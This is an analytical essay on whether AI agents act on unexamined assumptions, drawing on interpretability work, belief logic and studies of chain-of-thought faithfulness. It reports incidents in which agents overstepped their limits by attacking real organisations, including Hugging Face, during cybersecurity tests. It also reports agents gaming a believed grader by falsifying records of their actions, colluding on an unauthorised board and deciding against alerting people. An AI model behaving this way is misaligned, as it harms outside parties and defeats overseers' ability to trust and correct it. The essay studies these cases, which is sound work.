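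In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B conflicting information, such as a claim from the BBC that the capital of France is New York. They measured how often "Paris" and "New York" could be decoded from the activations while the model reasoned. Amplifying one of the two changed the final answer in 67% to 85% of cases. Given examples labelled with such measurements, the models could often predict the measurement for a new case well above chance. This task is far easier than reporting, unprompted, a belief that no one has tested for.

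There is also evidence that models describe their own processing inaccurately. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point to earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the method a model said it had used to add two numbers had little to do with the one it had actually used.

A correct report can also mislead. Sonnet 4.5's answer that a line has 46 characters is correct, but being asked the question brought the number into the J-space. Someone who relied on the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had been considering line length all along.

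These experiments concern something active in the current context, but a developer would also want to know about a model's lasting habits, such as treating everything in a test folder as a copy. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary prompts. The disposition had left traces that the model could put into words, but this doesn't show that the model would describe the disposition if asked.

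They also found that training a model's statements about its conduct can change the conduct. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. Haiku had to write a short progress summary, and another model scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. The training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. In a second test, with role-play scenarios that called for deceiving a user, the training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for such words raised it only to 0.23.

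Statements and actions can draw on the same representations, at least after training designed to connect them. The result does not show that a model can report a habit it acquired in some other way. The agent may have learned to trust folder names from thousands of examples in which nobody discussed doing so.

### Stating something and acting on it

In Fagin and Halpern's logic, an agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes. This is a problem if we treat implicit beliefs as those that guide action and a model's statements as signs of its explicit beliefs, because a model can state something it does not act on.

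Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

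Stating a proposition and acting on it can combine in four ways. The database examples in the table are invented.

| Combination | In the database case | In an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| States it and acts on it | The agent writes that the database is a test copy and deletes entries without a backup | Sonnet 4.5 says that a passage is in Spanish and continues it in Spanish |
| States it but does not act on it | The agent writes that the database is live, then treats it as a copy | After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 says that the passage is in French but continues it in Spanish |
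| Acts on it but does not state it | The agent treats the database as a copy and never mentions this | Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at the right width, with no numbers in the lens |
| Neither states it nor acts on it | The agent never mentions that auditors need the old entries, and deletes them | GPT-3, trained on a name followed by a description, does not give the name when asked about the description |

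The logic can easily represent an agent that acts on a belief without stating it, since purely implicit belief was meant to describe this case. An agent that states a belief without acting on it is harder to represent. Sometimes the mismatch is only apparent. The agent may believe that the database is live but delete the entries anyway because it gives more weight to the employee's instruction. This explanation does not fit the Spanish passage, since the model had no reason to answer in one language and write in another.

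One response is that a statement expresses an explicit belief only if the model also acts on it. This preserves the logic, but asking the agent a question could then never establish what it explicitly believes. Another response is that the model treats different situations as possible in different contexts. That works for the Spanish passage, because the two tasks came in separate runs, each with its own question. It would not work for an agent that writes "this database is live" and, a few steps later in the same context, treats it as a copy.

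We could also describe what a system asserts and what it acts on separately, without assuming that either implies the other. This allows all four combinations. The drawback is that we then have no logical reason to expect a system's answers to predict its actions, so researchers have to check case by case whether they do. This fairly describes the situation with language models. However, the French answer came from artificial interference, so it does not show how often what a model asserts differs from what it acts on in normal use.

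### Agents whose beliefs are open to inspection

Logicians find it easier to work with agents they build themselves. In *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) gave a learning agent a belief base like Lorini's. The agent crosses a grid in which monsters called wumpuses occupy unknown squares. It dies if it enters a wumpus's square, but it can smell a wumpus from an adjacent one.

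When the agent notices no smell at its starting square, it adds "there is no smell here" to its belief base as an explicit belief. Its background information includes the rule that if there is no smell here, there is no wumpus on the next square. The agent therefore implicitly believes that the next square is safe, and a program can verify this by checking whether the conclusion follows from the belief base and the background information. Before each move, the agent discards any action whose safety does not follow from them. In the experiments, this protected the agent from harm and improved the results of its learning.

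A database agent of this kind could have a rule against deleting anything unless "this is a test copy" follows from its belief base and background information. That doesn't follow from the entries being old and the database being in the test folder, so the agent would leave the records alone, even if its belief base contained nothing about whether they might be live. It would delete them if its background information included the false rule that everything in the test folder is a copy, but an investigator could find that rule by reading the information. The investigator could also see at once whether the belief base contained anything about live databases, whereas an empty readout from a neural network might only mean that the lens had missed something.

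## Whether unintended actions come from unexamined assumptions

A language-model agent has no belief base that investigators can read, so they have to infer why it acted from what it did, what it wrote and what its context contained. An unexamined assumption is one of at least five explanations that could account for the lost customer records.

| Explanation | How it would account for the deletion | What might have prevented it |
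|---|---|---|
| Unexamined assumption | The agent treated the database as a test copy and never considered that it might be live | Mentioning the possibility |
| Considered false belief | The agent asked itself whether the database was live and wrongly decided that it was a copy | Better evidence |
| Unintended goal | The agent was trying to leave as little data in the folder as possible, which nobody wanted | Different training or instructions |
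| Rule knowingly broken | The agent knew that the database was live and that it must not delete live data, but deleted it to finish the task | Permissions that rule out the deletion |
| Incompetence | The agent meant to spare the customer database but wrote a command that covered the whole folder | More skill, or a safer tool |

More than one explanation can apply to the same action. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule may still have the goal its developers intended, such as finishing the job, but give the rule too little weight. Incompetence can cause a false belief, as when an agent misreads a label.

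### Why one action rarely decides between them

An action depends on both what the agent believes and what it wants, so someone who sees only the action can explain it by assuming different beliefs or different desires. In the earlier database calculation, one agent might clear the database because it is almost certain the database is a copy, even though it cares a great deal about live data. Another might clear it while thinking the chances are even, because it hardly cares about live data and sees more value in clearing out a copy than the first agent does.

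| | Confident agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it gives to the database being live | 0.05% | 50% |
| Value of deleting the entries if it is a copy | 10 | 19.99 |
| Cost of deleting the entries if it is live | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected value of deleting at once | 9.495 | 9.495 |
| Expected value of checking first, at a cost of 1 | 8.995 | 8.995 |

Both agents delete at once, and both prefer doing so by the same margin. We can construct such a pair from almost any starting point by multiplying the probability of a situation by some number and dividing the value of every outcome in that situation by the same number. This leaves the expected values unchanged. The exception is a probability of zero, which multiplication can't change.

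Written answers can be just as ambiguous as actions. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a hidden character, whose answers would be similar whether the character was Alan Turing or Claude Shannon. More observations help only if investigators can hold something fixed, so experiments designed to separate the explanations might change what the agent knows while keeping its goals the same.

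A well-known hard case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, so general incompetence is a poor explanation. The usual explanation is that it had learned an unintended goal, reaching the end. But its goal might instead have been to get the coin, and it might have assumed the coin was at the end. Both explanations predict the same moves in every training level.

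Running past a coin in plain view counts against the second explanation only if the network could recognise a coin. If it could, an agent that wanted coins should have given up its assumption when it saw one. But during training, the network could have succeeded by heading for the end without distinguishing the coin from its surroundings. If nothing in the network represented the coin, it is hard to see how the agent could have wanted it or had a belief about where it was.

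Training the agent on levels with the coin in varied places should fix the problem whether the mistake lay in its goal or its belief, so we could not use a successful fix to determine which explanation was right. We also cannot tell the agent that the coin might be elsewhere, because it does not process language. For a system this simple, there may be no fact about which explanation is right.

### Useless keys and wrong maps

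Language-model agents can present the same puzzle. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, cross square grids with 7 to 15 cells on each side. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The researchers computed the best possible moves with a standard algorithm for comparison.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still went for the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model learned to associate keys with goals, because collecting keys is so common in games. The model may have assumed that a key must be useful for something, or it may have had an unintended goal of collecting keys. As in CoinRun, the moves alone are not enough to tell which.

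The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations, including where it placed the walls, the goal and itself. Of the model's moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were the best possible moves on the reconstructed map. For small and medium-sized grids with few obstacles, the figure reached 88%. The researchers concluded that many apparent failures came from false beliefs about the surroundings and did not show that the model lacked a goal.

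This is some of the most direct evidence that wrong beliefs can explain an agent's mistakes, but the percentages are probably less impressive than they look. The probe reconstructed the model's map with only about 70% accuracy overall, and some of the errors may come from the probe instead of the model. In an open grid, up to two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to any given goal, so a wrong map will fit some mistakes by chance. The researchers describe their results as largely correlational. A stronger test would be to alter the map inside the model and check whether its moves change accordingly.

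Even if the maps accurately reflect what the model believed, they don't show that it was making assumptions. The true positions were always in its context, so a map with the wrong positions probably means that the model misread the grid and formed a false belief through incompetence. The maps also don't show whether the model ever considered that the goal might be elsewhere.

### Models that took real companies for part of an exercise

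In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

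Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that this had happened in six of them. The models' written reasoning about whether their targets were real differed considerably.

| Model | What it wrote or concluded about the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It took a real company for the fictional target. It later recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four |
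| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation | Continued and never revisited the question |
| An internal research model | It treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of the run, then concluded from new evidence that its target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 provides the clearest example of a false belief that a model had examined. It considered whether the environment was real and wrote that a real attack would be "NOT okay", but it wrongly concluded that the environment was staged. One reason was that it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof of staging.

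The argument from the date works only if the real year was not 2026, which Mythos 5 seems to have assumed. A language model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so the model could easily treat the present as earlier than it is. An unexamined assumption may therefore have supported a belief that the model examined. Anthropic does not report whether Mythos 5 considered that the date might be correct.

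After settling the question, the model interpreted later events to fit its answer. When automated scanners began installing a software package the model had published, it took this activity for a scripted part of the test. This looks similar to De Jager's description of people who check something once and then take it for granted.

Opus 4.7's actions are harder to explain. Anthropic says that when the model kept going after recognising that a system was real, it did so because it believed this was part of the challenge. But the company reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have had the same false belief without writing it down, or it may have known that it was attacking an outside company and not given this enough weight. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the secret information, so the model had no explicit rule to break.

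The internal research model comes closest to an agent that gives up an assumption. It changed its mind when it found that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. However, it was responding to evidence rather than a bare mention, and evidence could also have changed a considered belief.

The prompt had raised the subject of the internet and given the models a reason to think they were not connected to it, so none of them had simply overlooked it. But they may not have considered that the prompt could be wrong. An agent can have a good reason for a belief without ever considering that the source of that reason might be mistaken.

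Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their goals and conduct match what their developers intend), because the models had received false information and realistic targets are common in such exercises. The company also admits that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. Anthropic has an interest in how people classify the incidents, although it published details that count against its models.

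In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the model had received the same false information in all four incidents. The Straits Times reported that the fourth had turned up in test sessions missing from the first review, and that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, would investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR's investigation may clarify the cause of the incidents.

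A controlled comparison would be more informative than transcripts. Developers could repeat the exercises in a sealed copy of the internet and tell some models that they were connected to the real one. If those models left outside companies alone, their earlier false belief would be a good explanation for the intrusions. But models can recognize that they are being tested without saying so, which would complicate the comparison.

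Reviewers can also find considered beliefs in transcripts much more easily than assumptions. Anthropic can describe Mythos 5's mistake in detail because the model wrote out its reasoning. If another model took something for granted and never wrote about it, reviewers would see only its actions. The small number of clear assumptions in these incidents is therefore weak evidence of how common such assumptions are.

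### The check that agents feared

The Anthropic review began after a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

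The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw cannot be used that way, so the task is impossible. Many agents recognised this and looked for some other way to get a passing score. They soon worked out the required answers by another route, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained through the intended flaw.

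Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never ran this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked.

The agents explicitly believed in a check that did not exist, so their belief was not an assumption in de Jager's sense. They discussed the check constantly and called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had seen the answer too early. They also ran experiments to learn more about the grader. They had evidence for their belief, since the task instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they had read a paper on ExploitGym that seemed to describe such a check.

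In an essay on the incident, LaNeave overstates what happened by arguing that AI systems can act on rules they have invented for themselves. The agents' instructions contained the rule, and the agents were mistaken about whether anyone would enforce it. LaNeave's proposed test is more useful. Researchers would tell agents exactly what the evaluator can see and what it will penalise, then check whether they still try to hide things. If the agents stopped, this would suggest that their false belief had caused the concealment.

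A better candidate for an assumption is one the agents rarely discussed, that they did not need to hide their reasoning from graders. They worked hard to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a grader with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the basis of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading it, or they may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. At least one agent briefly asked itself whether anyone was recording its thoughts, but it is unclear whether the others ever considered the question.

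Unexamined assumptions do not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face in the first place, since the evidence suggests that many knowingly broke a rule. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

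Unintended goals probably contributed too. AI systems that helped with the investigation reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, and classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. An agent could fall into several categories, and nobody checked the classifications closely.

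Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which is hard to explain if all they wanted was to pass. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the report cannot establish how much of it came from wanting a passing score and how much from wanting to help. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called on companies to examine the motives behind such incidents and the conditions that produced them, as The Decoder reported.

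The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. That bias should have made the agents look more innocent than they were, so it gives little reason to doubt the finding that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. The investigators also support this finding with quotations.

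Most of the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had also run into an obstacle, either an impossible task or a target they could not reach. Pan found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took more unsafe actions in a simulated environment as they tried to get around more errors. An obstacle helps predict when an agent will do something unintended, but it fits several of the explanations. A blocked agent may break a rule it knows about, or it may end up in situations where its assumptions no longer hold.

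### Whether agents ask before acting

An agent that asks a question before it acts has considered at least one alternative. An agent that doesn't ask may have overlooked the alternatives, dismissed them, or expected that nobody would answer. A low rate of questions alone would therefore not show that agents act on unexamined assumptions.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search all the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident for agents that considered alerting people to what was going on. They found between three and six, all of which decided against it. The reasons the agents gave included that reporting was not their task and that they had no way to reach anyone. Some agents consulted one another instead. One asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

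The agents that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied in *Agents of Chaos* asked many questions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had their own email accounts, stored memory and wide control over their machines. The eleven case studies include destructive commands, leaks of private information and reports of success that the state of the system contradicted. They show that such failures happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not set out to measure how often.

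These agents readily asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own, but they did not necessarily ask about the right things. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered. The unexamined assumption was a person's, since whoever wrote the instruction evidently took for granted, as most people would, that one reply is enough. The researchers tried having the agent keep track of its own replies, and eventually told it to answer only unread messages.

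In the first case study, a researcher called Natalie gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, and asked Ash to keep it secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

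Ash may have taken for granted that the reset would delete the message. It may have believed, after some thought, that Natalie was entitled to approve the reset. It may also have cared more about keeping its promise than about its owner's email, which would be closer to an unintended goal. A more competent agent might have found a way to delete one message. The reset fits all of these explanations. Ash asked before acting, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account, and her answer could not have corrected a mistake about whose permission it needed.

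## Whether direct questions and written reasoning miss what a model acts on

Ash explained its plan and asked for confirmation before it reset the email account, and neither step brought the mistake to light. The following argument suggests that evaluators who rely on what a model says will sometimes have the same experience:

1. An explicit evaluation records only what a model says, in its answers or in its written reasoning.
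2. Some of what guides a model's actions never appears in what it says.
3. Asking a model about something it takes for granted makes it consider the matter, so its answer describes a different state from the one it acts in.
4. Explicit evaluations can therefore pass a model that will act on a bad assumption.

By definition, explicit evaluations record only what a model says. Premises 2 and 3 need evidence, and premise 3 applies only to questioning, because reading the reasoning a model wrote during a task adds nothing to the model's context. That reasoning may still leave out what the model acted on.

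The conclusion is only that an unsafe model can pass such evaluations, which a single example would establish. A developer deciding whether to rely on them needs to know how often this happens. Even if a model never mentions a particular assumption, its answers to other questions may show that it is generally careless, in which case the evaluation would catch the problem indirectly.

### Questions about hypothetical situations

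Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questionnaires are a poor way to measure the safety of agents. They apply the standard of construct validity, which psychologists require of personality tests. For example, people who score high on a test of extraversion should also behave like extraverts. To meet this standard, a safety questionnaire needs the model's answers to generalise to what it does as an agent inside a harness, and its behaviour to generalise across the many situations it will meet in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first requirement.

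They describe four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and an agent at work. Nobody points out the morally important fact to the agent, as in their example of a model that might copy itself. The agent builds its actions from small steps that may each look harmless, while a questionnaire usually offers a short list of options. The agent also responds to the results of its earlier steps, and its harness gives it plans and a memory. The database agent differed in all these ways from a model that is only asked about deleting live data.

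The most relevant evidence cited compares the same model in chat and as an agent. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents, even when nobody tries to trick them. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Other evidence is weaker. One model with access to tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about dates, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. This shows that agents can do more than models without tools, but it is little evidence of whether they tend to behave worse.

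Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. If a model gives conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one of them is wrong about what it would do. A newer paper, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), suggests that capable models are more consistent than this implies. It asked models the same questions repeatedly, using questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, although models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. But repeating a question is an easier test than rewording it, and a model can also be consistently wrong about its own behaviour.

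The best defence of questionnaires is that they don't have to predict every action. Construct validity only requires answers to correlate well enough with behaviour, so a questionnaire could rank models usefully even if agents often departed from their answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

This reply is less helpful for unexamined assumptions. A questionnaire might correctly rank models by general caution and still contain no question about live databases that look like test copies. Adding such a question would alert the model to that possibility.

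### Stated probabilities and decisions

Researchers can also ask a model for a probability, which is easier to compare with its decisions than a general statement about its conduct. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition, and asked for a diagnosis based on the same evidence in a separate conversation. They tested whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the diagnosis.

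Their tests don't require the model to make the best decision every time, and the researchers don't need to know what it values. One test starts from the idea that a model's stated belief should contain everything it has picked up about the patient's illness that affects its decision. In symbols,

Pr(decision | stated probability, illness) = Pr(decision | stated probability)

Among patients given the same probability of illness, a model's decisions should be unrelated to who is ill. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses the condition in 50 of the 100. If 20 of those 50 are ill, but only 10 of the other 50 are, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

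The other test checks whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better for patients who have the condition. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, then looked for any way of valuing the available actions that would make the choices shift consistently from each group to the next.

Yamin and colleagues used four medical settings. Two used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used statistical models of fever and crying that a pediatrics expert had built. The AI models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers sampled 200 cases for each setting and ran each case five times.

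Every model failed the first test in every setting. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted whether each patient was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone, then from both that probability and the model's decision. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the mean squared error. A larger reduction means that the stated probability left out more of the information reflected in the decision.

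| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. In the example with 100 patients, knowing the model's decisions would reduce the error from 0.21 to 0.20, or by about 5%, which is close to the average for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Yet the patients the model diagnosed in this example were twice as likely to be ill as the others, although it had given all of them the same probability. A discrepancy that looks small in the table could therefore still matter to a doctor who relied on the stated probability.

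The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations of model and setting, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Another six were compatible with this but less clear, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated the condition. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that a capable model's stated probability summarises much of its behaviour.

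Passing both tests would not prove that a model held the belief it stated, because a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass. Failing shows that the stated number leaves out something relevant, which supports premise 2. But every prompt named the condition, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, so the missing information concerned a question the models had already considered.

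Bets are a more familiar way to compare words with actions. Someone who thinks a team has a 70% chance of winning should prefer an even bet on the team to an even bet against it. In 2025, Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether the direction of language models' bets matches their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite this work as evidence that models' statements and actions are inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues object that Pal's team had no formal account of when a belief and an action should correspond. A model that states its confidence truthfully might still refuse a favourable bet because it is cautious about gambling.

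A model's statements can also disagree with one another. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models reasoned privately about their chances in a debate and then expressed their confidence as a bet. When the bets were public and the private reasoning contained a number, the bet did not match that number in about 20% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the bet or only the reasoning would miss the conflict.

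### The reason a model gives for its choice

A model can also choose consistently while giving a poor account of why. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

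Freedman and Toni inferred what drove the choices from 400 training problems, each of which they presented in several ways. They fitted the equation

logit Pr(A) = *β*₀ + sum of *β*ₖ · *d*ₖ over the four attributes

Here *d*ₖ is how many levels better option A is than option B on an attribute, and *β*ₖ is that attribute's weight in the model's choices. If efficacy has a weight of 2 and drug A is one level better on it, efficacy contributes 2 in favour of A. If safety has a weight of 1 and A is one level worse, safety contributes 1 against it. If the drugs are equal on the other attributes and *β*₀ is zero, the model should choose A about 73% of the time, and efficacy is the driver of that choice.

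On new problems, the equation predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0% of the time. The models hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, so they were not naming attributes at random.

The 61% figure probably understates how accurate the models' reports are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the predicted choice. In the roughly 20% of cases where the prediction was wrong, that attribute favoured the option the model had rejected, so the model would rarely have named it. If no reports matched the driver in those cases, about 76% would have matched in the rest.

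Close trade-offs explain some of the remaining mismatches. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model had made, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases where the two leading attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11% of cases where one was clearly ahead.

They also tested which attribute mattered more in 314 cases where the model named one attribute and the equation identified another as driving the choice. Removing the equation's attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named. The named attribute therefore often had some influence, but the equation was better at identifying the more important one.

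This is fairly direct evidence that models give incomplete accounts of what guides them but, as in the medical experiments, all the relevant information was in the prompt. The models misjudged how much each attribute had counted, which is an easier mistake to make than overlooking a possibility altogether. Reasoning before answering usually made these judgments more accurate for the GPT-5 and Qwen models but less accurate for Ministral.

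### Cues that written reasoning leaves out

An evaluator who reads a model's chain of thought may see things that the model would not mention if asked. To test how much the chain of thought leaves out, researchers plant a cue in a prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern, or suggested an answer and attributed it to an expert. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but did not mention the cues in their explanations.

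The models in Turpin's experiment lacked the training that today's reasoning models receive. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young 2026, a different Young from the co-author of the questionnaire critique) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with a cue pointing to a particular wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the cue. This happened 10,276 times, and Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged the cue.

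The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge more cues. The rates also depended on how Young counted acknowledgements. An alternative method that looked for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

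| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase-based method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
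| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue shows why the methods disagree. The phrase-based method accepted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on that belief. A model can mention the professor's opinion, give its own argument and still choose the answer because of the professor, which an evaluator looking only for a mention would miss.

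DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of cues in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three possible explanations: the newer cues were more explicit, the model might have changed, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. We therefore cannot tell from these two figures whether models have become more likely to acknowledge what influences them.

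Some of the counted influences may also not be real. Young ran each question only once without a cue and once with each cue, so a model might occasionally have switched to the suggested answer for an unrelated reason. The model would then have had no influence to acknowledge in its reasoning.

An evaluator who sees only the final answer can miss much of what the reasoning shows. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the task asked for one option from a list, and a model may leave the cue out of such an answer simply to be brief.

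*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omitted cue as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because reasoning can honestly describe only part of what led to an answer. The researchers counted a model as faithful if any of several attempts was faithful. By this measure, allowing more attempts raised faithfulness a lot when the cue was a professor's opinion, but very little for some other cues. They interpret this as a sign that the professor's opinion shaped the reasoning each time, even when the model did not mention it. But more attempts also give a model more chances to mention a cue, so the increase is not strong evidence on its own. Their automated judge also missed many of the mentions it was supposed to detect.

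The distinction matters less for finding a bad assumption than for judging whether a model's reasoning is deceptive or made up. If the database agent's reasoning had accurately described how it decided which records were old but left out the influence of the test folder, the developer would still have had no warning.

Planted cues are often blatant, and few real tasks contain a tag that gives away the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary details that influence decisions without appearing in the reasoning. They had seven models decide whom to interview for a job, approve for a loan or admit to a university. Another language model read 30 of the applications for each task and suggested details that might matter. For each detail, the researchers then created two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without it,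 and compared the decisions.

They flagged a detail if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where its decision changed. Dismissing the detail as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it did not.

In one example, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, although the applicant's finances were identical. In its reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the loan, but wrote that other strengths outweighed the debt when it approved the loan. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

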